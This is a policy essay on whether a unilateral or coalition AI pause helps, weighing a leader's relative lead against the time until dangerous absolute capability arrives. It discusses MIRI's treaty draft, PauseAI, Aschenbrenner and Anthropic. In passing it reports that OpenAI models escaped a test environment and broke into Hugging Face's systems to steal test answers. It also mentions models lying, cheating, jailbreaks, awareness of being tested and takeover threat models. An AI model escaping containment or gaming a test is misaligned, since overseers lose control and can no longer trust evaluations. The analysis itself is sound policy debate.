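# Relative lead or absolute capability: how to judge an AI pause when some states do not join

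## What it means to pause while others do not

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt, or a deep slowdown, in raising the capability of the most advanced AI systems. Safety research may continue during it. Only a few companies build such systems, most of them American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta) and some Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot), and no authority could order them all to stop at the same time. Arguments about a pause therefore tend to become arguments about those who would not join it. One can judge a pause that some developers do not join by who is ahead when it ends, or by when anyone first builds a system that could do catastrophic harm. People who accept the same forecasts can reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they use.

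Proposals differ in how much they would stop. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. This would set a limit on capability. Over 50,000 people had signed the institute's open letter when the newsletter issue *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reported on it. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, would instead freeze the training and release of new models until Washington and Beijing can be sure that leading AI cannot escape human control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the mildest proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress and added that this "does not mean halting".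 Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asked the industry to slow down. A slowdown raises the same problem as a halt when others do not join, because a developer that works at half speed for a year loses as much progress as one that stops for six months.

### Who joins and who does not

In a unilateral pause, only one state stops. A company can also stop alone, as OpenAI did for a time in 2026. In a coalition pause, several states stop together while at least one holdout continues. A holdout is a state, or a developer under its protection, that could build frontier AI and does not join. Amodei's plan includes a step like this, in which companies in democratic countries agree on limits among themselves. In a mutual pause, every state that could build frontier AI stops, or at least the two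 furthest along do. Rice's freeze is a mutual pause between those two.

A mutual pause depends on good inspection. If one state signs and then carries on in secret, the others are in a coalition pause without knowing it. NPR reports that observers keep asking how the United States would make sure that China complied. For now, there is no agreement to comply with. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new dialogue between the two governments on "super intelligence". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue covers exchanges on model testing and communication about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow down.

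This debate usually focuses on the United States and China because American companies lead and Chinese companies are the rivals that most worry American policymakers. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap with American models despite US export controls, though China remains behind in making chips. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told NDTV that both countries see AI as one of their most important arenas of competition, if not the most important. But a pause that bound only these two countries would leave an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates free to continue. David Bellamy, a research scientist there, told NPR that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

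If China paused and the United States did not, the United States would be the holdout. So far neither government has agreed to slow down. Most of the American debate still assumes that the United States might pause and China would not, and there is evidence for the second half of that assumption. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown on safety grounds, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered the American calls for one by criticising "fearmongering". Yet in the same period China's cyberspace regulator issued a framework that stresses the need to watch whether AI is outrunning human control, so Beijing's objection is not simply that the danger is imaginary. Part of its objection is that it suspects American motives. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'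 is not real conflict*, Chinese experts told the state-backed *Global Times* that Americans on both sides of the argument want to contain China.

Even a mutual pause would hold everyone in their present rank, which gives a follower a further reason to refuse it. Bellamy makes this complaint about companies, arguing that whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market during an industry-wide freeze. A state in second place could make the same argument about power.

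### How the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development. Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said of the signers he knew, in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*; they wanted to have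 the option. The signers turned to a government because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* identifies as the statement's key sentence. On September 12 Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On September 15 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive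 edge* (2026).

The signers were less united than the list suggests. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote beside his signature that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The comparison fits only if whoever continues while others pause is better off for doing so. People who expect the first dangerous system to harm everyone, including its builder, do not accept that assumption.

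### A worked example

Relative lead is how far one party's AI capability is ahead of another's. People usually express it as a calendar lag, the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, such as Bellamy's six months. Absolute capability is the level a system has reached, regardless of who owns it. The danger threshold is the absolute level at which a system could cause a catastrophe.

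Nobody knows where the danger threshold is. Amodei feared in September that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet might be six to twelve months away, while Trump called the whole worry a hoax. There may also be several thresholds, since a system could be capable of a ruinous cyberattack well before it could permanently escape its developers. Companies have tried to set their own thresholds. Nolan reports that OpenAI, for instance, has pledged to pause development at the "critical" risk tier in its safety policy until it can build better controls. For the arithmetic, it is enough to assume one threshold that is the same for everyone.

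Suppose that at full speed the leader would reach the danger threshold in month 12 and the follower in month 18. The leader pauses today, in month 0, and later resumes at its old speed. The follower never pauses. "First arrival" is the date when the first of them reaches the threshold, and the leader's margin is how many months before the follower it gets there.

| Leader's pause | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | First arrival | Delay gained | Leader's margin |
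|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 12 | 0 months | +6 months |
| 3 months | Month 15 | Month 18 | Month 15 | 3 months | +3 months |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 18 | 6 months | 0 |
| 12 months | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 18 | 6 months | −6 months |
| 12 months, and the follower slows down | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 24 | 12 months | 0 |

If the leader pauses for six months, a follower who is six months behind catches up in month 6, just as the leader restarts. Both then need twelve more months, so they arrive together in month 18. If the leader instead pauses for twelve months, the follower still catches up in month 6 and is six months ahead when the leader restarts.

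First arrival does not move past month 18 in these cases, however long the leader waits. Write *T* for the month in which the leader would have arrived, *L* for its initial lead in months and *P* for the length of the pause. If the follower keeps its speed,

first arrival = *T* + min(*P*, *L*).

A unilateral pause can delay frontier AI by at most the leader's initial lead. If that lead is six months, a two-year pause would cause the same delay as a six-month pause, but it would leave the leader eighteen months behind.

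All of this assumes that the follower can keep its speed without the leader, and it may not be able to. Part of a follower's progress is diffusion, meaning gains from the leader's work through published ideas, hiring, purchase, theft or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). NDTV notes that US officials and American developers have accused Chinese firms of distilling American models without permission. Once a follower catches up with a paused leader, it can no longer gain from copying the leader, so its progress may slow.

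The last row of the table shows how this could affect the delay. The follower catches up in month 6, as before, but then has nothing left to copy. Suppose this cuts its speed to two-thirds, so that the remaining twelve months' worth of progress takes eighteen months. It then reaches the threshold in month 24, together with the leader, and the twelve-month pause has delayed the first arrival at the threshold by twelve months. The delay still has a ceiling, but it rises from six months to twelve. The results for the three-month and six-month pauses don't change, because in both cases the leader has resumed by the time the follower would run out of things to copy.

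The example also shows that a calendar lag is a poor guide on its own to catch-up time and to the date on which the follower reaches the danger threshold. Catch-up time is how long a follower that carries on needs to reach the frozen frontier. Here it is six months, equal to the calendar lag, whether or not the follower slows down afterwards, but the follower reaches the threshold half a year later if it does slow down. If losing a moving leader instead cut the follower's speed to three-quarters from the first day, the follower would need eight months to catch up and would still reach the threshold in month 24.

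A coalition can raise the limit on how long a pause delays the first arrival at the threshold. For example, a third developer might be on course to reach it in month 30. If the leader and the follower both pause for two years and the third developer does not, the threshold is first reached in month 30, eighteen months later than without a pause. The delay can't last beyond the date when the nearest holdout would reach the threshold, so each capable state that joins can extend it, up to the date when the next holdout would get there. If everyone joins and keeps to the pause, a two-year pause delays first arrival by the full two years.

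### Two ways to score the results

Relative lead is the leader's margin over the follower, which is six months without a pause. A three-month pause halves that margin, a six-month pause eliminates it, and a twelve-month pause puts the follower six months ahead. If the follower also slows down, the twelve-month pause leaves the two level, but the leader has still lost its six-month lead. By this measure, every unilateral pause in the table is worse than none, and the only remaining question is how much of its lead the leader can give up.

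Judging by absolute capability means looking at when the first dangerous system arrives, whichever developer builds it. A three-month pause delays that by three months and a six-month pause by six. If the follower keeps its speed, a twelve-month pause has the same result as a six-month one, because a dangerous system arrives in month 18 either way. If the follower slows down, the twelve-month pause has the best result in the table.

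For the first six months, each month of delay shortens the leader's lead by a month, so the pause scores worse on relative lead and better on absolute capability. If the follower keeps its speed, pausing beyond six months reduces the lead further without adding any delay, so neither score supports continuing. If the follower slows down, the two scores disagree again, because the same twelve-month pause eliminates the leader's six-month lead but delays the first dangerous system by a year.

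## The case that absolute capability decides

A lead is only worth keeping if the leader can use what it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, think nobody could. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. If they are right, the leader's six-month margin in the worked example has no value, because it only means that the catastrophe comes in month 12 instead of month 18.

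### Why the builder would not matter

The argument starts from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers create a modern model by running an automated training process that sets billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's draft treaty with a commentary, points out that developers still fail at easier tasks. They cannot reliably stop users from tricking a model into forbidden answers, or stop models from lying and from cheating on the tasks they are given. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only when systems are so capable that humans could not recover from a mistake, which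 would rule out the trial and error that engineers usually learn from.

The argument also requires a superintelligence to be both able and inclined to destroy humanity. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in The Argument, describes the second condition as the claim that such an AI will "almost surely" want something that destroys us as a side effect. Without hating anyone, it might remove humans to stop them from building a competitor, or use up what they need to live while pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival.

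The argument so far doesn't depend on who builds the AI. Laboratories in different countries train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so if the training doesn't produce the intended goals, it doesn't produce them for anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on their book's website, that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". If training does fail this way, a holdout that crosses the danger threshold would cause the same catastrophe as the leader would have.

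On this view a government gains nothing by staying out of a pause, so Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, they call AI development "a race to suicide". They note that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die. They think people who expect a country to break a treaty are picturing leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might take that risk.

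On this account, a government that holds out has the same interests as everyone else but mistaken beliefs. It will still act on those beliefs, and Scher and colleagues say that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This standard is purely absolute because it doesn't depend on who owns the AI or who their rivals are. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards such a system until one can be made safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks, and they accept it.

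They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so they limit computing power instead. They measure computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and compare hardware to Nvidia's H100 chip.

| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
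| Any other training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and approval by both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Groups of connected AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore reach the monitored range quite easily, but reaching the banned range would be impractical.

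The ban's threshold is below the training compute of some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The answers to *Chapter 13* on the book's website give the same reason for not waiting to see: "We don't know where the critical thresholds are."

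A cap on computing power would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, after two years a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. After four years, it would achieve what now takes 81 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that advances frontier AI, which they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Members would also have reason to worry about research in states outside the agreement, even those with few chips, because a published discovery would let everyone train more dangerous AI on the chips they already have.

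The draft departs furthest from older treaties in how it treats outsiders. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several failures, as India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but they don't think the world could survive even one such failure with superintelligence.

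Members of the agreement would, by default, refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Only members could own large AI clusters, under supervision, and this exclusive right is meant to give states a reason to join. Given credible evidence that any state was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its systems, seize its chips or destroy its facilities by military force. A member leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later resumed work towards superintelligence, members could still attack it.

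A state could decline to sign, but the members would still try to stop it from doing what they had agreed not to do. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to risk even war to enforce the ban. That risk makes sense if the alternative is extinction but looks reckless otherwise, so the enforcement clauses depend on the forecast of extinction more than the rest of the draft does.

### Loss of control and misuse

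An AI system can also cause a catastrophe by doing what someone tells it to. Scher and colleagues count cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI, but think humanity could probably survive them. They consider loss of control, in which an AI permanently disempowers humanity, the greater and less reversible risk.

The identity of a holdout matters more if the danger is misuse than if it is loss of control. Once a superintelligence has stopped following its developers, their intentions have little effect on the outcome. In misuse the system follows instructions, so the outcome depends heavily on who gives them. A developer that screens its users and guards its model against theft is less dangerous than one that sells access to anybody, and a government that wants a biological weapon is more dangerous than either. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pathogens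 therefore needs a separate argument to reach Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that the builder is irrelevant.

Absolute capability still matters because a careless holdout that reaches the level needed to help design a pathogen can give attackers that help even if it is years behind the leader. Delaying the first developer to reach that level is therefore not enough, since each further developer that reaches it gives attackers another possible source of help.

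A lead might help here in a way it doesn't against loss of control, because the leader could use its extra months to repair vulnerable software before attackers had comparable tools. Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical infrastructure against cyberattack, but they expect AI to be able to carry out the attacks before defenders have finished. They also suspect that some weapons, possibly biological ones, will stay much cheaper to use than to defend against.

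They think it is unimportant who builds superintelligence first, but only because they expect alignment to fail. If somebody did align a superintelligence, they write, it might give its owner "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power", and on the current path between one and ten people could control it.

### What a unilateral pause achieves

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. In both cases, as in the worked example, the pause can delay superintelligence only until the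 nearest holdout builds it, so cautious developers who hold back leave the outcome to the others.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky went further and argued that shutting down a single company or a single country's data centre does nothing to change the overall course. Taken literally, this is too strong. If he is right about how the race ends, a six-month delay would give everybody six more months of life, and governments could use the time to negotiate. On his premises, the pausing state also loses nothing of value by giving up its lead, because the race would end in its own destruction. A unilateral pause would therefore be better than no pause, although it would not prevent the catastrophe.

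A state that pauses also ensures that it will not build the fatal system itself. How much this reduces the total danger depends on why developers lose control of their systems. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and it drops to 10 percent if one developer stops for good.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the fault lies in a method all developers share. In the extreme case, the method either works for every developer or fails for every developer, so if it has a 10 percent chance of failing, the danger is 10 percent whether one developer uses it or two. This premise makes a holdout as dangerous as the leader, but it also means that one state achieves little by abstaining while another continues.

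### What pause advocates ask for

PauseAI, a volunteer movement with groups in more than 15 countries, is harder to classify. On China, its *FAQ* says the group is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Critics point to a sentence in the group's formal proposal: "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." The next line names the United States, and California specifically, as the place to start. PauseAI (2024) last revised the proposal in October 2024, and the quoted sentence was still on its website in May 2026.

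The proposal then says that the pause has to be global because nobody can expect countries to give up their competitive advantage for long if others don't stop too. So the critics have quoted the group correctly. PauseAI does want individual states to act now, but it doesn't expect them to hold out alone. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer" and that a treaty must also bind the developers who are willing to gamble.

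PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says the group does not expect any single country to pause. Alongside a treaty, it offers a second route, "a unilateral supply-chain pause". Very few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so a government with power over them could act alone to hold back developers in other countries as well as its own.

PauseAI also seems to care who builds first. Its *Mitigating pause failures* warns that if one country pauses, a "non-cooperative actor" might develop the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in all areas), and that this is "likely to be a bad outcome". PauseAI also wants advanced AI under democratic control, which is another reason to prefer some developers to others. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think a cooperative developer's superintelligence would be just as deadly as a non-cooperative one's.

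Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that critics of a pause keep attacking a unilateral American pause, which hardly anybody proposes. His post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a mock dialogue in which a supporter suggests negotiating an enforceable pause with China, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused alone. The supporter offers better objections, such as that China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, or that the world might lose the benefits of AI, but the opponent ignores them. As evidence for his complaint, Alexander cites the PauseAI FAQ, a passage in which Yudkowsky says that no country should have to stop and fall behind, and a plan from David Krueger, a speaker at recent pause protests. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of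 the world.

Alexander is right about the main proposals, and the MIRI draft supports him most clearly. He leaves out PauseAI's call for individual countries to act now, which is at least a partial exception. An opponent who worries about China racing ahead may also be worrying that China would secretly break a treaty. Alexander accepts this worry as legitimate, but it is an argument about inspection, which his imaginary opponent never discusses.

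Someone can also want a mutual pause without believing that every builder is equally dangerous. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander wrote that people who worry about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China" because they would hate to see dictators control superintelligence.

### Is the risk really the same for everyone?

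The weakest premise is that catastrophe is nearly certain and about equally likely whoever builds the system. Few experts think it is nearly certain. According to the PauseAI FAQ, AI safety researchers' estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome range from 2 to 97 percent, with an average of 30 percent. Among AI researchers overall, the mean is about 14 percent and the median is 5 percent. PauseAI warns of selection effects in both groups, since people tend to go into safety work because they are worried and into AI because they are hopeful.

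Yudkowsky and Soares say that a leader who sees a 5 percent chance of killing everyone hasn't understood the threat. That is awkward for them because, on PauseAI's figures, the median AI researcher sees roughly the same odds.

Scher and colleagues anticipate this and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, given that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument for a mutual halt but a much weaker one for ignoring who is ahead. At 10 percent, humanity still has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and in some of those cases the owner of an obedient superintelligence would have the unrivalled power that Scher and colleagues describe. A government that believed the 10 percent figure would therefore have good reason to seek a treaty and, if it couldn't get one, to care who won.

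Advocates of the equal-catastrophe view do not claim that all developers are equally careful. Yudkowsky told the *Times* that he rates the people running OpenAI below their competitors and some of the staff at Anthropic above them, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, but he added, "None of this makes a difference." That reply works if the task is far beyond all of them. If the careless developer has a 99 percent chance of disaster and the careful one 97 percent, choosing between them matters very little compared with stopping both. If the figures are 30 and 5 percent, the choice is very important. The claim that the risks are equal therefore depends mostly on the claim that they are close to 100 percent. Unless disaster is nearly certain, it would need its own evidence about how different developers handle safety.

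*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the near-certainty of doom cannot be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are not neutral, since they published the piece on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, and say critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. A reply on LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, defends the book by arguing that current models are probably aware when someone is testing them, and that a model which cannot yet escape or take over may have no reason to try. This is a fair reason to distrust reassuring test results, but someone who put the probability of doom at 30 percent would still need a positive reason to raise it to 99.

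The premise also may not last, because Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about current techniques. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the halt once alignment researchers had a record of success going back years. If the pausing states reached that point while a holdout kept using the old methods, the risks would no longer be equal, and it would be very important that the holdout not build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves, a comparison that would be unnecessary if every builder were equally sure to fail.

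## The case for keeping the lead

If it matters who builds the technology, a pause can do harm even though it delays it. In the worked example, a six-month pause delays the first dangerous system by six months but uses up the leader's entire lead. People who oppose a unilateral pause think losing the lead does more harm than the delay does good.

People who want to keep the lead give three reasons, and someone can accept any one of them without the others. The first is safety, because a leader with a rival close behind risks losing its lead if it takes time to be careful. The second is values, because the leading state may shape how the whole world uses AI. The third is leverage, because a state that is ahead has something to bargain with.

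### Room to slow down later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the safety argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and make years of progress in months. He writes that developers may have to stop during that period, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can still control their systems. A developer with a two-year lead could do this and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks the developer with the smaller lead would almost certainly keep racing instead.

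Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, raises a milder form of the same worry. It argues that with Chinese rivals close behind, companies feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

An early unilateral pause uses up the lead before the leader needs it. In the worked example, the leader could use its six-month lead to pause today or in month 11, when its best model is one month short of the danger threshold. Either way, the leader and the follower both build their first dangerous system in month 18. But during the later pause, safety researchers can spend six months studying a system that is almost dangerous. During the earlier one they study today's models, and the leader then has to approach the threshold with a rival that has already caught up.

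But the leader has to recognise month 11 when it comes. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, and a leader who saves its pause for the last moment may pause too late. The best reply is probably that a leader who still has a lead can use it a little at a time as warning signs appear, though this works only if the signs come before the disaster.

A lead over China doesn't by itself let an American company slow down, because the company's nearest rival is usually another American company. To use the lead to gain time, the government would have to make all its companies slow down together. Washington and Beijing both have that power over their own developers. The closer a foreign rival is, the surer a government has to be of the danger before it uses the power. Officials might restrain their companies on moderate evidence if the nearest foreign competitor were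 two years behind, but they would want near certainty if it were two months behind.

A unilateral pause might not tighten the race. If the United States stopped for long enough, China would pull far ahead and have more room to slow down than anyone has today. China might also relax once it had nobody to catch, or slow down because it could no longer copy American models. Americans can test their intuitions by imagining that China had credibly stopped first and asking whether their own government would speed up or slow down.

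Someone who wants to keep the lead can answer that the first two outcomes are possible but less likely than a closer race. The third is partly right, but the gap still closes. In the last row of the worked example, the follower slows by a third once it has nothing to copy, and the leader still loses its six-month lead.

The possibility that China pulls far ahead raises another problem for the safety argument, which on its own supports a wide gap whoever is in front. A cautious China with a two-year lead would have as much room to slow down as a cautious America with the same lead. The argument supports an American lead specifically only if American developers would use it better.

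Anthropic offers some evidence that they would. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are worrying, but they are better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. A model that refuses to help criminals might still escape its developers' control, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were made by OpenAI, an American company.

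Aschenbrenner considers a healthy lead to be about two years. In June 2026 David Sacks, until recently President Trump's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A six-month stop of the kind Aschenbrenner has in mind would use up most or all of that. If Sacks is right, the United States doesn't have a healthy lead by Aschenbrenner's standard and would first have to build one.

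### Who sets the rules

The argument from values would hold even if AI never escaped human control. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which Anthropic points out has limited how far they could go. Powerful AI could remove that limit by doing the work instead. Aschenbrenner adds that if robot police and soldiers obeyed a single leader perfectly, there would be no more coups or uprisings, and a dictatorship could last forever. He says his concern goes beyond the belief that "our values are better". Because he doesn't know what the right values are, he wants the future to belong to societies that can notice and correct their mistakes.

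A more immediate version of the argument concerns Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. It can find weaknesses in software and chain them together by itself. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because Chinese companies sell cheaper rivals to its models.

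The company describes two scenarios for 2028. It expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by then, and compares this level of AI to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

| | Commanding American lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | 12–24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chinese access to American chips | Smuggling and the use of foreign data centres increasingly fail | Loopholes stay open and export controls loosen |
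| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies make their networks harder to enter | Chinese hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure |

In the near-parity column, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, and the harm comes from China putting them to use faster and selling them for less. By this standard, a pause can do damage even if China never takes the lead. A three-month pause that cut a six-month lead to three months would be a move towards the bad scenario.

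Anthropic wants the government to do three things about this. The first is to stop Chinese laboratories from getting American computing power through loopholes. Prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies can also legally use restricted chips in foreign data centres, because export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The second is to punish distillation and help American companies detect it. The third is to promote American AI abroad, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

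Anthropic thinks the first measure could work because China makes so few advanced chips. The company cites an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese producer, supplies 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

These measures would widen the gap by slowing the follower, without requiring American developers to slow down. That should also interest people who want a pause. Suppose the measures moved the follower's arrival in the worked example from month 18 to month 30. The lead would grow from six months to eighteen, and so would the longest delay the leader could achieve by pausing alone.

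Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that any such lead would last. The space race had a finish line, the first Moon landing, but AI has none. A state could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Otherwise, the rival keeps catching up, helped by the leader's own progress.

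Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, which it released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1.

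Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, and warns that the word "race" can give the false impression of one. But a temporary lead can still be valuable. A state that stays a year ahead gets each new capability a year earlier, and can use that year to repair its software before a rival has the tools to attack it. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having and that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing experience, which a rival can't get from a research paper.

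A good deal therefore depends on whether a lead in AI comes more from chips or from ideas. Anthropic thinks it comes from chips, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need computing power. Arbel and Tokson think o1 shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves. R1 is good evidence that a particular breakthrough can spread in months, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if Chinese developers had a tenth of the computing power and could no longer distil American models, since nobody has yet enforced the controls that Anthropic wants.

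If AI can improve itself, a small lead might grow with every round of improvement. Arbel and Tokson consider this and expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. If they are right, a follower would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. Neither side has much evidence, because the systems in question don't exist yet.

Arbel and Tokson criticize using China as an excuse for not regulating AI, but their point about leaks also helps the case for a pause, because a follower that relies on the leader's progress will slow down when the leader stops.

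### What a leader can bargain with

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" as long as the race is close. He contrasts it with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of weapons each, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained very little. If a few months' lead in AI is enough to dominate everyone else, a side could gain that dominance by cheating, so each would expect the other to try.

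He would therefore have the United States get clearly ahead first and negotiate afterwards. Once China knew that it couldn't win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is the bargain in which states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Anthropic claims more modestly that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

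On this view, a state that pauses alone gives up a lead it could have traded for concessions. It can still threaten to resume, but the threat gives it much less leverage once the follower has caught up. Most people who favour treaties to cut nuclear arsenals would still object if NATO scrapped all its nuclear weapons before negotiating. A small unilateral cut is different because it can show goodwill and leave a working deterrent, but a state with only a six-month lead in AI has little room for such a gesture.

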